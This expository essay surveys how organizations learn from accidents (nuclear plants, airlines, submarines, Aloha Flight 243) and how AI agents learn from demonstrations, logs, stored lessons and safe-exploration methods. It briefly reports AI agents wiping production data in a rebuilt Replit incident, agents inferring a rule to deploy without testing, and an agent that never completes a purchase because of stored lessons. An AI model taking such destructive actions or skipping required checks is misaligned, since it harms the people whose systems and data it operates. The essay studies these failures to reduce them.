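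It is hard to tell how much INPO has improved safety. American plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and the oil spill commission thought INPO deserved some of the credit. But the NRC was also demanding more of the plants after Three Mile Island, and there was no group of American plants without INPO for comparison. INPO also did not prevent the corrosion that inspectors found at Davis-Besse in 2002. It keeps its grades confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid but prevents outsiders from checking its judgment.

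The commission was more critical of the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute set the industry's standards and was also its main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could already achieve. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, companies and regulators made tankers safer but did too little to apply the lessons to offshore drilling.

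### Do organizations improve after other people's failures?

Case histories can show how one lesson got lost, but not whether organizations usually learn from others. Four statistical studies come closer to answering that question. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) examined airlines. Peter Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) examined coal mines, and *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which he wrote with Vinit Desai, examined rocket launches. KC, Staats and Gino's *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013) followed heart surgeons.

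| Study | Records | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Haunschild and Sullivan | US airlines, 1983–1997 (1,781 airline-years) | Airlines improved more after accidents and incidents with varied causes |
| Madsen | Fatal US coal-mining accidents, 1983–2006 | Companies learned to prevent disasters from their own and from others' |
| Madsen and Desai | Orbital rocket launches worldwide | Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and kept the knowledge longer |
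| KC, Staats and Gino | 71 surgeons, more than 6,500 operations over ten years | Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from others' failures than from others' successes |

Haunschild and Sullivan measured how varied an airline's recent troubles were with the formula

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes that were of type *i*. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The average airline had 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across its recent events went with 1.66 fewer.

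One airline executive gave the researchers a plausible explanation. Within a year, a pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. Two icing accidents might have led only to a reprimand and a new rule about ice. Because these accidents looked so different, the airline searched for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had pressured both the pilot and the mechanics.

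The benefit of variety applied mainly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they had departments that studied other airlines' accidents. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. That total rises every year while engines improve and regulation gets stricter, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these changes from learning. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley later found that airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, which is better evidence because it concerns the accidents themselves.

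Airlines can also respond differently to the same information. British Airways recommended a change to part of the Concorde's landing gear in 1995. Air France had not made the change when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

The four studies disagree most clearly about how much people learn from their own failures. Rocket organizations learned more from their failures than from their successes, while surgeons did the reverse. KC and colleagues explain the surgeons' results with attribution theory, a psychological account of how people explain events. People tend to credit their successes to their own skill and blame their failures on circumstances, such as a very sick patient. They are less inclined to make excuses for somebody else. A rocket failure is harder to explain away, since nobody disputes that the rocket was lost, and an official inquiry normally looks for the reason. If this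 explanation is right, having a colleague review their failures might help surgeons learn more from them.

Some of the improvement that organizations show after their own failures could be due to chance. An airline that has an unlucky year will probably do better the next year even if it learns nothing. That luck can't easily explain why a mine improves after a disaster at a different company. The evidence for vicarious learning is stronger in that respect, although new equipment or regulations could have made all the mines safer at once.

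### Why survivors' bad habits can look wise

People who want to learn from others often start with those who have done well, which makes risky practices look better than they are, as Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Risky practices produce both large successes and large failures, but organizations that fail tend to disappear, so anyone who looks around for examples sees too few of the failures.

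Suppose 200 companies run similar plants. Half always carry out a safety check, and half skip it, saving $1 million a year each. Each year, a company that does the check has a 0.5% chance of an accident that closes it, and a company that skips it has a 5% chance. After ten years, about 95 of the companies that do the check and 60 of the others are still in business. None of these 155 companies has had a serious accident, and each of the 60 has saved $10 million. A consultant who visits all 155 will find no sign that the check prevents accidents. Yet if an accident costs $100 million, skipping the check raises a company's expected losses by $4.5 million a year, far more than the $1 million it saves.

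Reading only accident reports creates the opposite problem, because a habit can look dangerous just because it is common. In this example, 40 of the 45 companies that closed had skipped the check, but that is about what we should expect if 90% of all companies had skipped it. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know how common the habit is among organizations that have not had accidents.

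Denrell's argument also applies to research on high-reliability organizations. Researchers who study only successful aircraft carriers wouldn't notice if other organizations had also let junior staff make decisions in an emergency and had failed.

### Did reliable organizations inherit other people's trial and error?

The main objection to the Berkeley group's account of carriers is that the crews the group observed in the 1980s were following procedures that earlier crews had developed through trial and error that killed many people. In 1954, according to the Naval Safety Center, US naval aviation lost 776 aircraft and 535 people. Its rate of major accidents fell from roughly 50 per 100,000 flight hours around 1950 to about two by the late 1990s, though the definition of a major accident changed over the years.

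Airlines have a similar history. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures showing that American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–1960 and 3.8 in the early to mid-1980s. At Alaska Airlines the rate fell from 95.5 to 3.3. An observer who saw only the end of such a period could easily miss that the low rate resulted from many earlier failures, and think the airlines had learned without them.

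This objection is largely right about where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't follow that failures were the only source. Carriers became safer partly because the Navy adopted the angled flight deck, a British invention that lets a pilot who misses the arresting wires take off again instead of running into parked aircraft. Engineers could work out the advantage of this design on paper and test it with practice approaches. Such inventions, better engines, better training and the lessons of crashes all helped lower the accident rate, and nobody can tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

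Organizations also don't learn from failures automatically. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. In 1963, the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing 129 people. Investigators traced the flooding to a faulty pipe joint, but they also found poor specifications, maintenance and records. Within 54 days the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program that certifies every part of a submarine that keeps water out or helps it recover from flooding. Program managers, who answer for cost and schedule, can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved.

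As of 2011, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the program. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Better technology must have helped, but the Navy had decades of losses to learn from before 1963 and kept losing submarines. The difference after the Thresher was that the Navy had a system for turning one loss into requirements for every boat.

Learning from an earlier accident therefore takes work, as Three Mile Island's operators discovered. An aircraft carrier's crew has to teach its lessons to thousands of new sailors every few years, most of whom never saw the accident behind a given rule. In 1961 the Navy began to standardize how crews operate each type of aircraft, so that pilots who change squadrons don't have to learn new habits. The Berkeley group's observations usefully describe how an organization retains such knowledge, though they don't explain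 much about how it first acquired it.

### Are some accidents bound to happen?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organization could learn to prevent certain accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems are prone to them when they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in one department rarely harms another, while an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures happen there all the time, and a few of their billions of possible combinations will defeat every safeguard.

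*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) argues that engineers may learn little from an accident caused by a combination of failures. Each component may have failed in a familiar way, so the accident teaches them nothing new about valves or warning lights. The same combination will probably never happen again, so preventing it achieves little. The only complete defense is not to build systems that can fail this way.

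Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, where a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag hiding an indicator light and a stuck relief valve all coincided. The full combination may well have been unique, but the part that destroyed the core had happened before at Davis-Besse, where operators faced a stuck valve and a rising water level and made the same mistake with the emergency water. Perrow's theory may describe other accidents correctly, but several engineers had more or less foreseen this one, even though it is the most famous example of a supposedly unforeseeable accident.

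Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many alarming close calls in a system that had seemed reliable because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder. The shooting set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer drove out to stop them.

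Sagan thought that organizations often fail to learn from accidents because learning is politically awkward. Leaders would rather blame an operator than a design they approved, and secrecy keeps units from learning about each other's mistakes. Haunschild and Sullivan make a similar point about airlines, which tend to assume that they have solved the problem once they replace the pilot they blame.

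Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that they had described how some organizations did much better than anyone expected, and had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. Perrow suggested in 1994 that airlines might have relatively few serious accidents because information about errors spreads efficiently among them. This comes close to conceding that organizations can learn from one another's errors, at least in an industry with many flights and open investigations.

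Some of the dispute is about whether to focus on how much organizations reduce risk or how much risk remains. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If better organization makes each plant ten times as safe, the chance falls to about 10%. The Berkeley group would be right that organization made a large difference, and Perrow would be right that a disaster was still quite possible. Whether 10% is acceptable depends on how bad the disaster would be, and research on organizations can't settle that. Sagan's challenge is harder to answer because he questions whether organizations are as safe as their records suggest.

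### Accidents that reveal what no test could have shown

Downer thinks both sides overlook another kind of accident. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died.

Boeing's engineers had planned for possible cracks in the aircraft's skin. Metal straps divided the fuselage into ten-inch panels, so that a tear would open a small flap and release the air safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. To test it, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. Boeing also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many as it was designed to withstand in service, and found no major cracks.

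Unlike the test fuselage, the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, flew in warm, salty air, and had imperfectly glued metal sheets. Salt water got between the sheets and corroded them, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a whole row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

Engineers can't test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, so they use their theory of how metal fails to decide which conditions matter. If the theory is wrong, the tests are likely to leave out the conditions that would expose the error. Downer calls an accident that results from this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a well-founded belief turns out to be false. Such accidents are most likely in new designs, and they will happen again until someone finds the cause. In 1954 a de Havilland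 Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up and fell into the sea. Investigators could not work out why, and a second Comet broke up four months later. After the second accident, they recovered the wreckage and discovered that metal fatigue had started at the corners of the square windows.

The Aloha accident may not be as pure a case as Downer suggests. The industry already knew that the skin of some early 737s was prone to cracking, and the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance program for failing to find the damage. Downer answers that inspectors who believed cracks grow slowly would not have seen the small ones as a warning. He also notes that the airline faced few if any penalties, which suggests its maintenance was not unusual.

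Even if Downer is right that some failures have to happen once, organizations can affect how much harm the first one does and how much everyone learns from it. Because Flight 243 landed, engineers could examine the damaged aircraft, and they changed how they inspect every aging airliner. Downer thinks that if it had vanished into the ocean, other aircraft would have failed in the same way. An operator can also watch its oldest and most heavily used equipment most closely, since an unknown kind of wear is likely to appear there first.

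Manufacturers can limit such surprises by changing their designs slowly. Downer points out that they took a long time to replace aluminum with composite materials, despite the obvious advantages, because they had learned over decades how aluminum cracks and how to inspect and repair it. Much of that knowledge came from crashes, and a good deal of it would not apply to a composite wing.

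## How AI agents learn from the records of others

An AI agent can learn from other people's records by copying good demonstrations, training on logs that mix good and bad decisions, or reading accounts of what went wrong. Copying requires demonstrations of every kind of situation the agent will meet, but nobody has to score them. Training on mixed logs requires a score for each outcome and enough examples of at least one good way to do the job. Reading requires only text, but the agent has to recognize when a lesson applies.

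### Copying good demonstrations

In imitation learning, developers record what a skilled person or program did in each situation and train a policy to do the same. If $s_i$ is a recorded situation and $a_i$ the demonstrator's action in it, training looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

An agent can learn from the records of others without failing at anything itself. For example, Dreamer 4 imitated human Minecraft players before it practiced in its world model.

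The weakness of the method is that an agent's mistakes change what it sees next. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action once in 1,000 steps, as long as it stays in situations like the demonstrator's. A wrong action can take it somewhere no demonstrator went, where it has nothing to copy. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step and a task of *H* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then

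$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon H$ is small. For a task of 200 steps this comes to about 19 wrong steps. If the policy always got back on track at once, it would be only 0.2. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the worst-case figure. A test on the recorded situations can't distinguish the two policies, because both would score 99.9%.

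Real agents usually do better than the worst case. In the software repairs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 40% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong. If each step depended only on the one before it, a string of mistakes would last 1.7 steps on average.

Demonstrations of recovery from mistakes would help an agent recover from its own, but good operators produce very few. If they make a serious mistake once in 10,000 operations, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 demonstrations will contain none. Developers make the shortage worse if they keep only the runs that went well.

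Expert records also show little about why experts take precautions. Suppose an engineer always checks whether a database is live before deleting it. In a log of 1,000 checks, 999 find that the database is not live, and the engineer deletes it. One finds that it is live, and the engineer stops. An agent can match 999 of those 1,000 cases by running the check and deleting the database whatever the result.

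Developers can fill some of these gaps by putting the demonstrator into a bad situation in a simulator, much as Dick Koos did with the Apollo controllers, and recording how she gets out of it. They can do this only for situations that someone has thought of beforehand.

### Training on logs of mixed quality

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards, without letting the policy act during training. The policy can end up better than anyone whose work is in the log. For example, if one operator is good only at diagnosing faults and another only at repairing them, a policy trained on both operators' records can learn to do both well.

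An agent that learns from a log can also end up much worse, because the best-looking action is often one that few people tried. Suppose operators freed up disk space by compressing old files 900 times, which worked 80% of the time, and by deleting a cache four times, which always worked. An agent that trusts the averages will delete the cache, but four successes in four tries are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence.

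The usual protection is pessimism. The learner estimates each action's value from the log, subtracts a penalty that grows as the data get thinner, and chooses the action with the most left over. If $\hat{Q}(a)$ is the average reward of action *a* and $n(a)$ the number of times it appears in the log, a simple version is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \left[\hat{Q}(a) - \frac{1.22}{\sqrt{n(a)}}\right]$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the number 1.22 makes the remainder a 95% lower bound on the action's true average. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two actions compare as follows:

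| Action | Times in the log | Average reward | Penalty | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old files | 900 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Delete the cache | 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The learner compresses the files. If operators had deleted the cache 400 times and succeeded 380 times, deleting would score 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89, and the learner would delete the cache instead.

A short argument shows what pessimism guarantees. Write $b(a)$ for the penalty and $Q(a)$ for the true value, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than its penalty. Then, for every action *a*,

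$$Q(\hat{a}) \ge \hat{Q}(\hat{a}) - b(\hat{a}) \ge \hat{Q}(a) - b(a) \ge Q(a) - 2b(a)$$

The middle step holds because the learner chose the action with the largest remainder. Its choice is therefore at most 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 worse than compressing the files, however little anyone knows about the cache. So the log only has to cover one good way of doing the job. That suits high-stakes work, where careful operators avoid the bad ways.

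In a task with many steps, the learner subtracts a penalty at every step, so a plan scores lower the longer it stays in situations with few records. Counting records doesn't work when situations consist of text or images, because no two are identical. Engineers can instead penalize actions where several learned models disagree, as they do with world models, or actions that people in the log seldom took.

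A pessimistic learner still needs to know how bad an unseen disaster would be. Suppose deleting the wrong folder would cost 1,000 points, but nobody in the log ever did it. A learner that assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1 will be far too bold. If someone tells it about the 1,000 points, the simple penalty becomes 1,001 times as large, and it takes about 150 million records of an action to shrink the penalty to 0.1. That is far too cautious, because by the rule of three, 30,000 deletions without a disaster are enough to limit the expected loss from disasters to 0.1 points per deletion. Setting a good penalty for rare disasters therefore requires knowing what kind of disaster to expect, and a careful organization's log may not contain that information.

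### The hot-stove effect

People can also become too cautious after a few bad experiences. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They suggested that individuals and organizations may look averse to risk and change because they stop trying things that have gone badly.

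Take an option that pays +3 with a probability of 0.8 and −7 otherwise, so it is worth +1 on average. A learner tries it repeatedly and quits for good when its running average turns negative. One loss in the first three tries is enough for that, since even two wins followed by a loss add up to −1. The chance of quitting within three tries is therefore

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

or 49%. Within 16 tries it is about 60%. Learners who quit never find out that they were wrong, whereas a learner who overrates a bad option keeps choosing it and eventually notices. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if learners only choose a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it.

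A pessimistic learner with only its own data would do no better here. Rewards now span 10 points, so after three wins in a row the penalty is about 7.1, which leaves a value of −4.1. If doing nothing is worth 0, the learner will do nothing. The pessimistic learner avoids the option because it has little data, and the hot-stove learner avoids it because of a bad result, but neither collects the data that would change its decision.

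Other people's records can break this deadlock. Suppose 1,000 operators each try the option up to three times and stop early if their average turns negative. If each operator reports a personal average, the mean of those reports is about −0.23, which is misleadingly low. The operators have made about 2,440 tries between them, and the average over all those tries is about +1, which is accurate. The two figures differ because the operators who were lucky kept going and contributed more tries. With that many records the penalty is only 0.25, so a pessimistic learner would take the option.

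(If the −7 stood for a fatal crash, of course, nobody should be collecting 2,440 tries.)

### Lessons written after bad luck

Language models read a great deal about failure during pretraining, when they first learn to predict words from a huge collection of text. That text can include accident reports and postmortems, which are engineers' written analyses of outages. But a model that has read about a failure may still repeat it. In the rebuilt Replit incident, current models still wiped the production data in about half of the runs, more than a year after newspapers covered the original. Those models may never have read the coverage, or they may have read it and failed to connect it with the task.

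Developers can also keep a store of lessons outside the model and add some of them to its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. The agent usually writes these lessons itself after each run, so they are conclusions drawn from very small samples, much like the operators' opinions.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons steer later agents away from a good choice that failed by chance. He set up 256 imaginary tasks, each with two tools and a log of several hundred past runs. The better tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the latest result, and chose a tool for the next run.

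Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, the rate was 0.4%, although the session still had information about the failure. All the evidence in the lesson was already in the log. Six of the 11 models clearly showed the effect, and Nakayashiki could rule out a large effect in the other five.

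Some of these choices were defensible, because in logs with no statement that failures were independent of each other, a recent failure might have meant that the tool had just broken. The lesson's effect was 18 percentage points with those logs and about 4 points with logs that included the statement. In these sessions, the agents only named a tool and never ran it.

Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known at the time lowered the figure to 7.5%. Giving the model the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting it say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Organizations make the same choice when they decide whether every incident report must end with a corrective action.

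### Rules that outlive their evidence

A mistaken rule can return after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that running the tests makes a deployment fail, and stores the rule "deploy without testing." Its next ten deployments skip the tests and happen to go well. Someone then deletes the rule, but the records of those deployments remain, and an agent that looks for a pattern in them may well write the same rule again.

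Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared ways of storing experience on three benchmarks (household chores, online shopping and school science, all simulated) with three models. Each agent went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The average success rates over the nine combinations were:

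| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from the runs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary advice written for each task | 59.9% |

Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. The experiment is about what an agent stores more than how much. In a closer comparison, agents that stored their temporary advice for reuse did worse than agents that threw it away in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

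The evidence that errors in old rules lead to errors in new ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues counted a rule as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. Rules written from runs that had used a suspect rule were usually more likely to be suspect too. But the tasks where agents retrieved suspect rules may simply have been harder.

Discarding every rule is drastic, since a short rule is much quicker to read than a long record. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept both in WikiTrace, the system they describe in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. Every lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the full record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

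Over eight sets of tasks, agents scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records. They opened records on 22% of the easy text-based tasks and 44% of the hard ones, and the linked records seemed to help most on the hard ones. Memory can also break things that used to work, so Lee and colleagues counted failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without it. These made up 6.5% of attempts with lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. (Merely running the agent again without memory gave 9.7%, so much of this is ordinary variation.)

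They also examined 355 failures, from five memory systems, on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of them to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in only 20% of the cases. In the rest of that 52%, the agent applied a sound lesson where it didn't belong, misused it, or overlooked a better one.

### Showing a lesson only when it applies

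If sound lessons do harm in the wrong place, it might help to show them to an agent only when it needs them. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built *Sentry*, a program that does this. At each step, Sentry checks the agent's last few actions for signs of trouble, such as repeating a search or claiming something it hasn't seen. If it finds any, it shows the agent up to five lessons about that kind of failure. It then checks the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovered.

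In a controlled comparison, two versions of the system used the same fixed set of lessons and the same repair process, but one also kept every lesson permanently in the agent's prompt. This lowered the average reward in a simulated online store from 0.364 to 0.296, and the share of steps completed in recorded web tasks from 65% to 60%. An agent with a different memory system found a suitable product in one shopping task but kept comparing alternatives, as its stored lessons advised, and never bought anything.

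To test the advice, Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state at 200 moments when Sentry had stepped in, then continued from each copy with and without the advice. Agents recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was better with the advice in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

These experiments mostly used a small, 9-billion-parameter model, which may be worse than a large one at ignoring irrelevant advice. WikiTrace's agent, which used a different model, saw every lesson from the start and still improved. Even in Sentry's online store, agents that could always see the lessons did better than agents with no lessons, which scored 0.251.

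A more serious limitation for an agent that acts once is that Sentry provides a lesson only after a failure. That works for a repeated search, but a lesson about deleting volumes is useless after the volume is gone. To prevent irreversible errors, Sentry would have to respond to an approaching hazard, such as a deletion command that the agent has written but not yet run. Somebody would then have to list the hazards in advance.

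### Do agents use incident reports in operations work?

The closest equivalent of an accident report for a software agent is a record of an earlier outage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey from November 2026, audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services and found that none had been evaluated on learning from incidents. It also reports that no study had shown an agent resolving a fault with fewer resources when it recurred.

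Access to past records can make an agent perform worse. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran real software on a test cluster, broke it in 200 ways, and had agents find and repair the faults. An agent with no memory fully solved 62.7% of the incidents. An agent that could read summaries of all its past incidents and search the full records solved only 31.8%. It tended to settle on the first old incident that looked similar and keep pursuing that explanation after the evidence pointed to a different cause.

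The researchers' own system, SDO, solved 65.4%. After each incident, SDO writes a playbook that explains how to recognize and repair that kind of fault. It also writes a detector, a short program that checks the live system for signs of the fault. When a detector fires, the agent receives the matching playbook and confirms that it applies before acting.

In a separate test on 30 incidents with familiar causes, experience made SDO faster but no more reliable. Its median repair took 282 seconds, compared with 584 for the agent with no memory, and it solved 60% of the incidents, compared with 63%. In 30 incidents with unfamiliar causes, detectors suggested an irrelevant playbook nine times, but the agent rejected the suggestions and did as well as it would have without them.

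Lessons can also fail because the agent never looks for them. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, studied agents at a real air-drying plant in South Korea, whose operators keep a journal of incidents. They replayed the plant's data from four past incidents and asked four models to diagnose them. When the journal was available through a search tool, the agents used the tool in 4 of 80 trials. Joo and Kim then supplied the lesson of each incident in three forms and scored the diagnoses, with 1 as roughly full marks:

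| Incident | Lesson in the plant's description | Journal record in the prompt | Record only in the searchable journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumidifier switching on and off | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Shutdowns at low airflow | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Unit stopping itself in a cycle | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Settings changed from outside | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Agents did better on all four incidents when the researchers gave them the lesson. The original record worked at least as well as the lesson someone had distilled from it, which fits the results for WikiTrace. But the researchers had picked the right record in advance. An agent facing a new fault wouldn't know which record to read, and the plant's journal and documents total about 1.5 million characters.

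Permanent display did harm in Sentry, but the lessons there were instructions for recovering from problems. The plant's description held 24 pieces of knowledge about one set of machines, most of them facts that stay true whether or not anything is wrong. It seems sensible to display facts about a system all the time and to show recovery instructions only when a detector indicates they may apply.

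None of these experiments tested whether an agent can learn from a failure at another company. SDO learned from its own incidents, and the plant's agents read about the same incident they were diagnosing. The Agent Incident Registry could supply material for such a test, and Kumar and colleagues report that it already provides scenarios for security tests. Researchers could give agents reports of other companies' failures, then put the agents in a reconstructed situation with the same hazard but different details. If reading the reports cut the rate of data loss from 50% to 10%, 30 runs with the reports and 30 without would be enough to detect the difference.

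Such a test would probably have to start with simple situations, because agents still struggle with continuous operation. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of services while about 60 faults arrived over an hour. Many of the faults overlapped, and they arrived much faster than they would in a normal shift. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active.

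### One lesson for every copy

A developer can give every copy of a model a new lesson within minutes, whereas the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Staff turnover can also cause a human workforce to lose lessons, a problem that copies of a model don't have. A lesson in a text file is easy to inspect and withdraw, but this becomes much harder once training has built it into the model's weights.

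A wrong lesson spreads as fast as a correct one. When one airline draws a bad conclusion, the others are unaffected, and comparing their results may reveal the mistake. If every copy of an agent receives the same bad rule, no unaffected copy remains for comparison. Nakayashiki's experiment is somewhat reassuring about lessons that come from bad luck. When the latest run had succeeded, readers of the same misleading lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. But those readers could also check the lesson against a log of several hundred runs, which an agent in a new situation may not have.

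Shared blind spots also make it harder to check lessons. A second reviewer, like INPO's, helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two copies of one model each wrongly dismiss 10% of the important reports and share four fifths of their errors. Then 8% of the important reports get past both, compared with 1% if the copies erred independently. In Sentry, the same model acts, detects failures and judges whether the agent has recovered. Its judgments matched human annotators' more than 80% of the time, but a failure it can't recognize will never produce a lesson. The differences among Nakayashiki's 11 models suggest that a different developer's model might catch some of these failures.

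A developer can test a lesson by giving it to a randomly chosen half of an agent's copies and comparing the results, which an airline can seldom do. This is impractical for rare disasters. To have a good chance of detecting that a lesson had halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 470,000 runs in each group, and would see about 70 disasters across both groups. Near misses are common enough to use instead. If agents skip a required check in 17% of runs and the lesson lowers that to 10%, about 370 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the change.

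## How safe exploration methods work and what they assume

Other people's records leave gaps that an agent can fill only by acting. Safe exploration methods let it do so while limiting the harm. Some cap the average harm from the agent's actions. Others start with actions known to be safe and expand from them in small steps, or use a checker to screen the agent's actions or a cautious substitute that can act in its place. All of these methods depend on knowledge that someone supplies before the learning starts.

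### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with two scores. The agent collects rewards as usual, and it separately collects costs for harmful events. The designer chooses a limit *d*, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

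where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step *t*. If a single score charged 50 points for a collision, a shortcut worth 60 points would justify one. With a separate limit, no amount of reward justifies going over it.

But the limit applies to an average, so it permits some catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 1 toward the limit and ends the episode, and the limit, *d*, is 0.01. A policy that just meets the limit causes ten catastrophes in 1,000 episodes, on average. For a 95% chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 episodes, the designer would have to set *d* at about 0.00005. By the rule of three, showing that a policy met that limit would take about 60,000 episodes without a catastrophe, if catastrophes were the only evidence.

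An average also treats small, frequent harms like large, rare ones. A robot that scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1, has the same expected cost as a robot that wrecks itself once in 100 episodes, at a cost of 100.

The usual way to solve the problem is a primal-dual method, which maximizes reward minus a weight times the cost. The algorithm raises the weight when the measured cost is above *d* and lowers it when the cost is below *d*. The final policy may well satisfy the limit, but the algorithm can detect that the weight is too low only by exceeding the limit.

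In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their method, ZO-LBPG, with a recent primal-dual method on a small artificial problem with three limits. About two thirds of the policies that the primal-dual method produced during training broke at least one limit, while none of those produced by ZO-LBPG did.

ZO-LBPG adds a term to the reward for each limit. If $m_i$ is the margin by which the policy currently satisfies limit *i*, the algorithm maximizes

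$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + \eta \sum_i \log m_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, which pushes the policy back. The algorithm also keeps each update small enough to use up at most half of any margin. It finds out which way to move by trying slightly altered policies, and it keeps those within the limits too. For all this it needs a starting policy that satisfies every limit, and constants that bound how quickly the margins can change.

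The researchers also tried ZO-LBPG on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only eight parameters that they had added. ZO-LBPG never broke the harmlessness limit during training, while the primal-dual method broke it in 43.5% of its training steps. ZO-LBPG raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the primal-dual method reached 2.94. A policy counted as safe if its *average* harmlessness was high enough, so it could still write some harmful replies.

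The feedback came from simulated judges. Based on the experiment's settings, adjusting eight numbers over 300 training steps required about 157 million yes-or-no judgments, which would have been impractical to collect from people.

### Zero violations of an average

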